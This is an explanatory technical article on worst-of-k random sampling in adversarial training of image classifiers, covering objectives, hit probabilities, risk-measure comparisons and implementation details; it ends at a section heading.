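# Worst-of-k random sampling in adversarial training against image transformations

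## The problem worst-of-k training addresses

Worst-of-k training is a method for making image classifiers robust to ordinary changes in a picture, such as a small rotation, a sideways shift, a change of brightness or falling snow. At each training step, the program draws k random versions of each image and trains on the one the network handles worst. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, introduced it for rotations and shifts. Most of the core experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used convolutional networks, then the standard design for vision.

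Rotating an image can make an ordinary network mislabel it. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, show a picture that such a network labels correctly at most of the angles they tried, all within 30 degrees of the original, but mislabels as "airplane" at one of them. Newer networks remain sensitive to such changes. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, report that a flip or a rotation can make a model rely on an irrelevant part of the picture instead of the object, even when the model's label stays the same.

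The way a training step works explains why ordinary training leaves such errors in place. A classifier computes a probability for each possible label, using a large number of adjustable values called weights. The loss measures how bad that output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. In a training step, the forward pass runs a batch of images through the network and computes their losses. The backward pass then works back through the same computation to find the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the optimizer moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The backward pass is needed only to change the weights, so a forward pass is enough to find the loss on an image.

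Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the unmodified training images. If the network classifies an upright image correctly but misclassifies it when it is tilted by 12 degrees, the average does not include the loss on the tilted version.

### The min-max objective

The standard remedy is to change what training minimizes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that most later work uses, though they applied it to tiny changes in individual pixels and traced this type of formula back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Written for transformations, it is

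$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{t\in S}\ L\big(w,\,T(x_i;t),\,y_i\big)$$

Here w stands for the weights, x_i is one of n training images, and y_i is its correct label. T(x; t) is the image x after a transformation with parameters t, for example an angle and two shifts. The transformation set S contains all the parameter values the model should withstand, and L is the loss. The inner maximization finds the parameters in S that give the highest loss for each image, and the outer minimization finds the weights that make the average of these highest losses as small as possible.

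The inner maximization in the formula searches for the worst version of each image, which amounts to attacking the current network. The outer minimization chooses the weights. The two alternate because each change to the weights can change which angle is worst, so the result of a search done at the start of training soon becomes outdated. After each search, training proceeds as normal. Mądry and colleagues describe replacing the original image with the worst version found and taking the gradient there.

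Replacing the maximum with an average over S gives the formula for random augmentation, the common practice of training on one random transformation per image. The difference matters most for rare failures. If a network misclassifies an image at 1% of the settings in S, those errors barely change the average loss, but the maximum is the loss at the worst of them.

The objective also provides a kind of guarantee, since no transformation in S can make the network misclassify an image whose maximum loss is low enough. But this holds only for the true maximum. If the search misses the worst transformation, it underestimates the loss, and training then works on an easier problem than the one in the formula. So it matters a great deal how accurately the inner maximization can be done, and how much computation it takes.

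### Rotations and shifts as three numbers

For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues describe each transformation by an angle θ and two shifts, δu and δv. With the center of the image at (0, 0), the pixel at position (u, v) moves to (u′, v′), where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

Suppose a pixel is 10 places to the right of the center, at (10, 0). A rotation of 30 degrees moves it to about (8.66, 5), and a shift of 3 along the first axis then moves it to (11.66, 5). Because that is not a whole-number position, the software has to interpolate, usually with bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest pixels and gives the closer ones more weight. Corners that the rotated image no longer covers turn black.

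Engstrom and colleagues' transformation set allows rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. The shift limit is 3 pixels for MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes, 32 pixels wide), and 24 pixels for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, here 299 pixels wide). These limits became something of a convention. Yang and colleagues adopted them, and so did *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), a study of why robust training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

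The limits keep the labels correct. The objective assumes that y stays correct everywhere in S, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. Within 30 degrees, a person would give nearly every image the same label as before, even though the pixel values change a lot. The pixel-level attacks that Mądry and colleagues studied keep the altered image looking like the original by placing a small bound on how far any pixel may change. A rotated image falls far outside any such bound.

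Rotation lowers the network's accuracy even when it doesn't cut off any of the object. Engstrom and colleagues showed this by placing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame.

### Natural, random and grid accuracy

Three measures recur in this literature. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Random accuracy is the same share after each test image has received one random transformation from the transformation set. Grid accuracy is much stricter, because it counts only the images that the model classifies correctly under every transformation on a regular grid covering the set.

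The usual grid has 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, for a total of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 points. On CIFAR-10, the angles are 2 degrees apart and the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart. The grid includes the unmodified image, so grid accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy. The grid could in principle miss an error that falls between points, but Yang and colleagues tried a grid of 7,500 points on some of their models and found only slightly lower accuracy.

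Natural, random and grid accuracy can differ greatly. In the first version of their paper, Engstrom and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with standard training and found a natural accuracy of 92.6%, a random accuracy of 60.8% and a grid accuracy of 8.1%, on a somewhat finer grid of 1,519 points. In a later version, which used the 775-point grid, accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network's training had already included random shifts of up to 4 pixels.

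These are old networks, and newer designs do better, though the tests are not directly comparable. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. It applied the same rule, counting an image as correct only if the model was right at every point tested, but used only shifts. The shifts were up to 6 pixels on images 224 pixels wide, and pixels pushed off one edge re-entered at the opposite edge. The accuracy of one model, XCiT-Small, fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while a single random shift left its prediction unchanged on 91.4% of images. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, under combined rotation, shift and scaling, and found that robustness tended to rise with the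 number of parameters. So the gap is smaller than it was in 2017, at least for mild shifts, but scale and newer designs have not closed it.

### Why the obvious searches are awkward

Because the transformations have only three parameters, the natural way to find the worst one is grid search, which tries every combination on a grid. This works well for testing a finished model, but during training the search would have to be repeated for every image at every step. A single pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 38.75 million forward passes for the search alone. Engstrom and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor close to the number of grid points and ruled out grid search for training.

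Each extra parameter also multiplies the number of grid points. Adding five levels of zoom to the rotations and shifts would bring the grid to 3,875 points. More efficient searches can still provide a guarantee. Wang and colleagues, for example, divide the parameter space into boxes and keep splitting those that might still contain the worst case. Their program takes a few seconds per ImageNet image on average with ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. That is fast for an audit, but even at one second per image, a single pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 15 days.

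The other obvious candidate is gradient ascent, which Mądry and colleagues use for pixel changes. Bilinear interpolation makes the transformed image vary smoothly enough with the angle and the two shifts that a backward pass can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The attack starts from a random setting, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed setting if it has left the allowed set, and repeats. This is called spatial PGD, after "projected gradient descent", the usual name for the procedure even when it maximizes the loss.

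Whether gradient ascent finds a high loss depends on the shape of the loss surface. For pixel changes, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at local maxima (points from which every small step lowers the loss) that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. Almost any run therefore finds a maximum about as high as the others.

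Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation angle and shift for a few random images from each dataset. The surfaces were full of low local maxima, where gradient ascent stops long before it reaches a damaging transformation. MNIST had fewer of these maxima but had large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. They also marked the angles that fool a network on a sample of images and found them scattered in separate ranges, so a network can be wrong at one angle, right a few degrees further on, and then wrong again.

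Engstrom and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent fails because there are so few parameters, even though fewer parameters usually make a search easier. The reason may be that a 32 by 32 color image has 3,072 values to adjust, so a search that gets stuck in one direction can probably make progress in another, while a search over an angle and two shifts has few alternatives. This is plausible given some plots, but it hasn't been proved. The failure itself is better established. On one ordinary MNIST network, gradient ascent reduced accuracy only to 64%, while a full grid search reduced it to 0.01%. Yang and colleagues confirmed that grid search finds more errors than gradient ascent, but they also got good results from using five steps of spatial PGD in training, so a weak attack can still be useful for training.

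### Worst-of-k as the compromise

Engstrom and colleagues first describe worst-of-k as an attack on a trained classifier. The attack draws k settings at random from the transformation set, runs the model on each, and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Engstrom and colleagues then use the same search in training, with k = 10, replacing the exact inner maximization with what they call a "coarse approximation". The preprint appeared in December 2017, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published the work in 2019 under the title *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*.

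Suppose the program draws ten random transformations of one training image. Nine give losses below 0.3, and the tenth, a rotation of 14 degrees with a shift of 2 pixels, gives a loss of 2.9. The program updates the weights using only the tenth. The next time it reaches this image, it draws ten new transformations and tests them on the current network.

The number k is how many random transformations the method tries for each image. At k = 1 the method is random augmentation, since there is only one draw to choose from. As k grows, the highest loss among the draws gets closer to the true maximum, and with a very large k the method approaches an exhaustive search and needs a correspondingly large amount of computation. Because each draw is independent of the others, the search can't get stuck in flat regions or at low local maxima. Independence also means that earlier draws can't guide later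 ones, so if one setting almost causes a misclassification, the next draw is no more likely to land nearby.

The method also needs no gradient through the transformation. It searches using only forward passes, then runs one backward pass through the network to compute gradients for its weights, with the chosen image held fixed. Spatial PGD, by contrast, requires a differentiable implementation of the transformation. Worst-of-k can use any image-editing routine that accepts random settings, so it extends easily to effects like snow.

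"Worst" usually means the draw with the highest loss, but *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes choosing a draw that causes a wrong prediction, if there is one. These rules can select different draws. For example, a network may put 45% on the correct label and 50% on a wrong one for one draw, which is an error with a loss of 0.8. On another draw, it may put 30% on the correct label and less on each of the others, which is a correct prediction with a loss of 1.2.

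The models in that 2020 study trained for 200 passes through the data, so the worst-of-10 search tried about 2,000 transformations of every image over the whole run, compared with the 775 points in the grid. But those draws were spread over 200 successive states of the network, and at any one step all ten could still miss a damaging angle.

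## How likely k random draws are to find a damaging transformation

How often ten random draws all miss a damaging transformation depends on how much of the transformation set is damaging. For one image and the current weights, let the failing share p be the fraction of the set on which the network gives a wrong label. One random draw avoids the failures with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, all k of them avoid the failures with probability (1 − p)^k. The hit probability, which is the chance that at least one draw is a failure, is therefore

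$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Draws k | p = 20% | p = 5% | p = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 99.999% | 92% | 39.5% |

Ten random draws usually find a damaging transformation when such transformations make up 20% of the set, but usually miss them when they make up 1%. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, 11 draws are enough at 20%, but 230 are needed at 1%.

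Failing shares vary widely between images. Engstrom and colleagues measured the share of grid points at which a network misclassified each test image. Most images failed at only a few points, but a sizable minority failed at 20% or more. For a given average share, this variation makes random draws less likely to find a failure. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 39% of randomly transformed images, so the average failing share was 39%. Ten draws found no failure on 20% of images, compared with the 0.7% expected if every image had that same share.

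After training with random augmentation, failures on CIFAR-10 were harder to find with random draws. Ten draws found an error on 20% of test images and the full grid found one on 41%, so the draws caught about half of the vulnerable images. On the ordinary network, they caught more than four fifths (80% of images, against 97% for the grid). But on MNIST and ImageNet, the share caught differed little between the two networks.

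### How often training uses a failure

Because worst-of-k updates the weights on only one version of each image, the hit probability is also, very nearly, the share of updates that use a failure. (It is slightly too high when the program selects by loss, since a correctly classified draw occasionally has a higher loss than a misclassified one.)

When p is small, the k draws are unlikely to include two failures, so the probability of finding at least one is close to kp. At p = 1%, using ten draws instead of random augmentation's single draw raises the share of updates that train on failures from 1% to 9.6%, a nearly tenfold increase. At p = 20%, the share rises from 20% to 89%, only about four and a half times as much, because it can't go above 100%.

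The extra exposure to failures comes from discarding the nine easier draws. Training on the average loss over all ten draws would not have this effect. It would include ten times as many failures, but each would have a tenth of the weight in the gradient for that image. On average, the gradient would be the same as with a single draw, but less noisy.

Each epoch (one pass through the training data) uses fresh draws, so the chance of having trained on a failure grows over the run. If an image's failing share stays at 1% for 200 epochs, random augmentation trains on a failure twice on average and has a 13% chance of never doing so. Worst-of-10 trains on a failure about 19 times on average, and its chance of never doing so is about two in a billion. At a failing share of 0.1%, the chance of training on at least one failure is 18% for random augmentation and 86% for worst-of-10. But worst-of-10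 would still average only two such updates in 200 epochs, and the 198 updates on other versions of the image could easily undo their effect.

The failing share won't stay constant. If training works, it falls, and so does the hit probability. When an image's p drops from 20% to 1%, the draws go from finding a failure in most epochs to finding one in about one epoch in ten. An update on one tilted cat also changes the network's output on other tilted cats, so the network may learn to cope with a tilt that the program never drew for a particular image. The hit probability measures how often training encounters failures, and experiments are needed to measure the resulting robustness.

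### The objective that worst-of-k minimizes

Even when none of the k draws is a failure, the program trains on the one with the highest loss. To see the effect, we can rank all the transformations of an image by loss, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let the quantile function q(u) be the loss at rank u. For example, 90% of transformations have a loss no higher than q(0.9).

The rank of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of k ranks is below u only if all k are, which has probability u^k. Differentiating gives the density k u^(k−1), so the expected highest loss is

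$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L_1,\dots,L_k)\big]=\int_0^1 k\,u^{k-1}\,q(u)\,du$$

Worst-of-k minimizes this integral, averaged over the training images. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) point out in *MaxUp* that the gradient of the maximum is the gradient at the worst copy. The gradient at the worst of k fresh draws is therefore an unbiased estimate of the integral's gradient. Minimizing the integral is a milder problem than the min-max problem, which worst-of-k solves only roughly.

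The same quantity also appears in finance, where the draws are possible losses on an investment. *Analyzing distortion riskmetrics and weighted entropy for unimodal and symmetric distributions* (2025) includes it as a special case of nth-order expected shortfall. Sun and Yao (2017) study it under the name MAXVAR in *On coherency and other properties of MAXVAR*.

The factor k u^(k−1) is the weight on rank u. Random augmentation has k = 1 and gives every rank a weight of 1. With k = 10, the weight is 10 at rank 1, 3.9 at rank 0.9 and 0.02 at the median. The worst tenth of the transformations gets 65% of the weight, and the worst hundredth gets 9.6%. The true maximum puts all the weight on the single worst transformation.

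Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a closely related objective, is the average loss over the worst tail of transformations, for example the worst 10%. With that tail, the worst 1% of transformations get 10% of the weight, almost the same as under worst-of-10. The main difference is that worst-of-10 also puts about a third of its weight on transformations outside the worst 10%, which CVaR leaves out.

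Sun and Yao prove that the expected maximum of k draws is exactly a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail sizes. For k = 10, the most heavily weighted tail is the worst 11%, and the average tail is the worst 18%. To estimate the average loss over the worst 10% from only ten draws, one would take the worst of the ten, as worst-of-10 search does. Such estimates are too low on average. If an image's losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the worst tenth averages 0.95, while the expected maximum of ten draws is 0.91. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) analyzes this bias for small batches in general.

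The objectives are easiest to compare when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label. Each objective then depends only on the share of transformations that cause an error. For worst-of-k, it equals the probability that at least one of the k draws causes an error.

| Objective | Penalty for failing share p | p = 1% | p = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean (random augmentation) | p | 0.01 | 0.20 |
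| Worst-of-10 | 1 − (1 − p)^10 | 0.096 | 0.89 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | p/0.1, up to a limit of 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Threshold at 10% | 1 if p is above 10%, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True maximum | 1 if p is above 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

### The case for stopping short of the maximum

The threshold in the table comes from an argument that training should deliberately ignore the rarest failures. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes counting an image as a failure only if its failing share exceeds a chosen tolerance, such as 1%. Worst-case training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, and the paper attributes much of this loss to a few rare perturbations. A classifier that may ignore those could be robust to nearly all others with little loss of accuracy.

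They prove this for a simple problem, in which a linear classifier must separate two bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions, and each point can move anywhere within a small ball. If the classifier has to withstand every possible move, the gap between its error and the best ordinary error does not vanish as d grows. With any tolerance above zero, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that leads to the other class, so a random move barely brings a point closer to a mistake. This reasoning applies much better to pixel noise than to rotations and shifts, which have only three parameters and for which a random draw is often damaging.

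Because a hard threshold is difficult to optimize, Robey and colleagues train on CVaR instead. They draw several perturbations of each image, estimate the loss at which the worst tail begins, and train on the amounts by which losses exceed that level. In tests on CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise, about 88.6% of test images withstood at least 99% of the noise after CVaR training, compared with 82.3% after standard adversarial training and 79.2% after training on random noise. Accuracy on unmodified images was 93.8%, compared with 84.4% for adversarial training. But when an attacker chose the noise, the CVaR model's accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for adversarial training.

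*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that adversarial training usually gives better robustness even to random noise. In its main CIFAR-10 comparison, 98.0% of images met the same 99% criterion after adversarial training, against 92.6% after CVaR training and 94.9% after training on uniform random noise. However, these percentages include only images that the model classified correctly before any noise was added, and adversarial training classified fewer of them correctly. Multiplying by accuracy gives the share of all test images that were both correctly classified and robust, which was 82.2% for adversarial training, 83.2% for CVaR and 89.4% for random noise. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which images are counted. With noise four times as strong as in training, though, adversarial training is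 well ahead by either measure.

More recent work goes further and gives the examples with the highest loss less weight. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) generate adversarial examples by gradient steps with added random noise, then apply this weighting. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network and the strongest random noise they tested, the probability of withstanding the noise was 80.6%, compared with 77.0% for standard adversarial training. Accuracy under a gradient attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. They credit the reduced weights, but the effect seems to come mostly from how they generate examples, since the two figures were 79.8% and 32.2% without the reduced weights. The weighting is also very mild. At their example setting, a loss that is higher by 5 lowers an example's weight by only 0.5%.

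The threshold also has mathematical problems that worst-of-k avoids. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under the threshold, a classifier can mislabel the original image and incur no loss if it labels nearly all the perturbed versions correctly. For problems with two classes, the paper proves that a best classifier exists if the penalty is an increasing, concave function of the failing share p, meaning that each equal increase in p adds no more than the one before. CVaR and the worst-of-k penalty, 1 − (1 − p)^k, meet this condition, but the threshold does not. However, worst-of-k gives the unmodified image no special protection. If a network errs only on a tiny region around the original, the penalty is about kp, which may be close to zero.

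Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, found a second problem. For every tolerance, they construct a very simple family of classifiers from which no amount of training data guarantees a good choice under the threshold penalty. Minimizing the training loss works for such families when the penalty has a bounded slope, so that a small change in p can't make it jump. The worst-of-k penalty meets this condition because its slope never exceeds k. The guarantee gets weaker as k grows, which fits with the objective becoming harder to learn as it approaches the true maximum.

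Whether rare failures are tolerable depends on how the transformations arise in use. If a phone camera tilts a little differently for every picture, a 1% failing share means an error on about one picture in a hundred. If a security camera is mounted at an angle that causes an error, the error can recur in every picture of the same scene. If an attacker can choose the angle, any failing share above zero may be enough to let them cause an error.

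### Why extra draws add less and less

The *MaxUp* paper contains a theorem that shows how the pressure on the network grows with the number of draws. Gong and colleagues, who write m for the number of copies, consider Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel an independent random value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that, for small σ,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le m} L(x+z_i)\Big]=L(x)+\sigma\,e_m\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert+O(\sigma^2)$$

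Here z_i is the noise added to copy i, and e_m is the expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gradient ∇ₓL describes how the loss changes with the pixels, and its length measures how sensitive the network is at that image. Worst-of-m therefore acts like ordinary training plus a penalty on this sensitivity.

The proof starts from the fact that, for small noise, the loss on a noisy copy is about L(x) + g·z_i, where g is the gradient. The first term is the same for every copy, so only the largest g·z_i matters. Each g·z_i is a weighted sum of independent normal values, so it is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖g‖. The expected maximum of m such values is σ‖g‖e_m, which is the penalty in the formula. Gong and colleagues then use a known result that e_m lies between 0.23 and 1.41 times the square root of log m, so the penalty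 grows in proportion to σ√(log m).

Averaging over the copies instead of taking the worst removes the penalty. The noise is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, so g·z_i averages to zero and only terms of order σ² remain. The same happens at m = 1, since e_1 = 0.

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple formula for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The result is 1.54 for 10 draws, 1.87 for 20, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. Doubling the draws from 10 to 20 strengthens the penalty by about 21%, and increasing them from 10 to 1,000 only roughly doubles it.

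Unlike Gaussian noise, rotations and shifts have parameters with hard limits. Suppose that the loss rises steadily with the angle from −30 to +30 degrees. The largest of ten random angles is then about 24.5 degrees on average, and the largest of 20 is about 27.1. Ten draws get most of the way to the limit, so further draws can add little. Real loss surfaces have many separate peaks, as Engstrom and colleagues' plots showed, and a narrow peak can make the next draw far more valuable than either calculation suggests. The theorem explains why returns diminish on a smooth surface, but it doesn't give the right k for rotations.

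Random search is poor at finding damaging pixel noise. A typical noise vector has length σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. In the same small-noise approximation, an attacker who pointed a vector of that length along the gradient g would raise the loss by σ√d‖g‖. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, so the worst of ten random draws raises the loss by only about 3% as much as the attacker would.

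### The effect of the number of parameters

When a transformation has more parameters, failures can occupy a much smaller share of the set. Suppose a network fails only when every parameter lies in a particular window covering 20% of its range. With one parameter, the failing share is 20%, and it takes five draws on average to find a failure. With three parameters, such as an angle and two shifts, the share is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it takes 125 draws on average. With eight parameters, it takes about 390,000.

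A ten-draw search therefore hits the window with probability 89% for one parameter, 7.7% for three and 0.0026% for eight. Each image gets 2,000 draws in 200 epochs. With three parameters, about 16 of them would land in the window. With eight, the expected number is 0.005, so nearly every image would go through the whole run without a hit. A grid fine enough to hit such a window would need as many points as random sampling needs draws on average, which is 125 in three dimensions and 390,625 in eight.

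Pixel noise is an extreme case, with one parameter for every pixel value. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, adversarially chosen noise reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 1.25%, so almost every image had a damaging perturbation within the allowed range. Under random noise from the same range, accuracy was 91.3%, and the network classified 79% of images correctly under at least 99% of the random perturbations. For any of those images, ten draws have at most a 9.6% chance of finding a failure.

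The chance that k random draws find a failure depends on the failing share, and extra parameters reduce that share only if the failure depends on them. Suppose that a network fails on an image whenever the rotation exceeds 24 degrees in either direction, out of an allowed 30. The failing share is 20%, and it stays there if the transformation set also includes shifts, zoom and brightness changes that don't affect the error. Ten draws still find a failure 89% of the time. Similarly, a snow effect might use thousands of random numbers to place the flakes, but if the network fails whenever the snow is dense, regardless of where the flakes are, only the density affects the chance of finding a failure.

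## Writing the training loop and counting its cost

Worst-of-k changes only how the program prepares each batch. The loss function, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule can stay as they are. In the notation of the min-max objective, one training step on a batch of m images is:

```
set the network to evaluation mode
for each image j:
    best_loss[j] = -infinity

without recording gradients, repeat k times:
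    for each image j:
        t = a random draw from S
        loss = L(w, T(x[j]; t), y[j])
        if loss > best_loss[j]:
            best_loss[j] = loss
            best_t[j] = t

set the network to training mode
batch_loss = average over j of L(w, T(x[j]; best_t[j]), y[j])
compute the gradient of batch_loss with respect to w
update w with the optimizer
```

In practice, the loop over images is a single forward pass on a batch of m transformed copies, which returns m separate losses. The search takes k forward passes on batches of the usual size. For each image, the program stores only the highest loss so far and the parameters that produced it, then rebuilds the copy with the highest loss for the update. For an effect with many parameters, like snow, storing the random seed or the copy itself is simpler.

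### Choosing the transformation set

A transformation range that does little harm in random augmentation can be too wide for worst-of-k, because a copy with a wrong label usually has a high loss. Suppose that 2% of the transformation set makes an image's label false, for example by pushing a small object out of the frame. Random augmentation then trains on a false label in 2% of its updates on that image. If the mislabeled copies have the highest losses, worst-of-10 trains on one whenever at least one of its 10 draws is mislabeled, which happens in 18% of updates (1 − 0.98^10). Inspecting a few hundred of the chosen copies before a long run can catch this problem.

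The images in the training set may already be tilted, and this affects how wide the range should be. Yang and colleagues work out the consequence. Suppose that photographs of some object tilt by up to 15 degrees either way. A photograph at one extreme needs a turn of 30 degrees to reach the other. Since the program doesn't know how far each photograph is tilted, it has to search 30 degrees in both directions for all of them. Some copies will then end up at 45 degrees, which is beyond anything that occurs in use, and the label has to be right there too. To find the widest acceptable range, Yang and colleagues suggest timing people as they label rotated images and keeping the angles at which their reaction time stays about the same. (Some experiments also train on a wider range than they test on.)

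Any augmentation already in the data pipeline adds to the range of transformations. If a search over shifts of up to 3 pixels is added to the standard CIFAR-10 shifts of up to 4, an image can move by 7 pixels, more than a fifth of its width. Yang and colleagues avoided this by removing the standard random shifts from their worst-of-k runs and keeping only the left-right flips.

How the software fills empty corners also matters. Engstrom and colleagues tried both the usual black and a mirror image of the nearby pixels. Networks trained with one kind of filling did much worse in tests with the other. A network trained with one of the two chosen at random for each image roughly matched the better result in both tests.

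Changes in weather, unlike rotation, have no exact formula. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) trained an image generator, controlled by a few random numbers, to make such changes, for example turning a clear picture of a street sign into a snowy one. They used the generator as the transformation T in a version of worst-of-k that they call Model-based Robust Training.

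With a learned transformation, the label is only as reliable as the generator. Robey and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, with a generator that raised the contrast. They saved the generator at eight points during its training, from 10 to 4,000 iterations, and trained classifiers with each version, using k = 10. Classifiers trained with the earliest version, which produced only noise, did about as well on high-contrast images as classifiers with ordinary training, and accuracy rose as the generator improved.

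### Choosing the sampling distribution

Engstrom and colleagues draw each angle and shift uniformly from its range, which is the natural choice when every setting matters equally. But what counts as uniform depends on how the setting is expressed. If zoom varies from half size to double size, drawing the scale factor uniformly enlarges the image two thirds of the time, because the interval from 1 to 2 is twice as long as the one from 0.5 to 1. Drawing the logarithm of the factor uniformly makes enlarging and shrinking equally likely.

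The distribution also determines what the method optimizes. Worst-of-k gives most weight to the worst tenth or so of transformations, measured by how often they are drawn. If the program rarely draws large angles, failures at those angles count for little, even if they are severe.

An unbounded distribution also has no worst setting for the search to approach as k grows. If a single parameter is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the loss rises steadily with it, worst-of-10 trains at an average value of 1.54 and worst-of-50 at 2.25. Increasing k makes the search more thorough and the training images more extreme, so an experiment that varies k changes both. A bounded range puts a fixed limit on how extreme the images can become.

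The 2020 paper on Model-based Robust Training draws each of the generator's control numbers uniformly between −1 and 1. Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes a version of the same work, uses a standard normal distribution instead. The 2020 paper trained the generator on normally distributed values, with two controls for small images and eight for larger ones. The difference between the distributions grows with the number of controls. All the controls fall between −1 and 1 in 47% of normal draws when there are two, but in only about 5% when there are eight, so uniform sampling with eight controls leaves out most of the settings the generator was trained on.

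### Scoring the copies

During the search the program needs only the losses, so it should turn off gradient recording. Normally, a forward pass stores every layer's output for the backward pass. Without recording, the program can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it.

With 64 images and k = 10, the program can score the copies in ten passes of 64 or one pass of 640. Ten small passes need no more memory than an ordinary training step. One large pass is often faster, especially for a small network that leaves the graphics processor (GPU) partly idle, but it needs about ten times the memory of a small scoring pass. The copies themselves take up little space. A color image 224 pixels wide occupies about 0.6 megabytes at standard precision, so 640 of them occupy less than 0.4 gigabytes.

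On ImageNet, Robey and colleagues cut the batch size from 64 to 32 for their methods, explaining that the GPU had to hold several copies of each image. A search that discards copies as it goes would avoid most of this memory use. But their update trains on the unmodified image as well as the chosen copy, so the backward pass covers twice as many images, which alone could require halving the batch.

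#### Training mode or evaluation mode

Batch normalization and dropout layers behave differently in training and evaluation modes, so the program has to score the k sampled transformations in one mode or the other. The algorithms printed in Gong et al. and Robey et al. don't specify which.

Batch normalization rescales the values inside the network using their mean and variance. In training mode, it computes these from the current batch and updates a running average of them. In evaluation mode, it uses the running average. If the copies are scored in training mode, the loss on one copy depends on which other copies are in the batch.

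Scoring in training mode also changes the running averages. By default, each pass in PyTorch moves them a tenth of the way toward the current batch's values. With ten scoring passes for every update, about 85% of the weight in the averages comes from scoring and 15% from the copies used for training. This may be harmless, since random copies probably look more like ordinary test images than the worst copies do. But changing k also changes the normalization, which makes it harder to tell what caused a difference in accuracy.

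Dropout sets a random selection of internal values to zero in training mode and does nothing in evaluation mode. If it is active during scoring, a copy can get the highest loss because of an unlucky selection, and the update will then use a different selection. Suppose that transformations and dropout each add normally distributed variation with the same standard deviation σ. Picking the highest of ten noisy scores gives a copy whose true loss is 1.09σ above average, compared with 1.54σ without the noise. (The factor is 1/√2.)

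Evaluation mode avoids all these problems, and the finished network will run in that mode anyway. But the copy with the highest loss in evaluation mode may not have the highest loss during the update. Early in training, the running averages can also lag behind the weights, which makes the scores less reliable. Another option is to keep batch normalization in training mode during the search but stop it from updating the running averages.

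#### When each copy has its own label

Some augmentations change the label along with the image. CutMix, for example, pastes a patch from one picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. Gong and colleagues used CutMix in their ImageNet experiments with their method, MaxUp, which makes four such mixtures for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The program has to store the mixed label with each copy and use it both to score the copy and to update the model.

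Raw losses are harder to compare here because the lowest possible cross-entropy loss depends on the mixture. A network that outputs the correct mixture still has a loss of 0.69 on an even mix of two labels, but only 0.33 on a mix of 90% and 10%. The search therefore favors even mixtures, even when the network predicts them well. Subtracting this minimum from each loss before comparing would remove the bias. Rotations and shifts don't have this problem, because every copy of an image has the same label.

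### Choosing one copy per image

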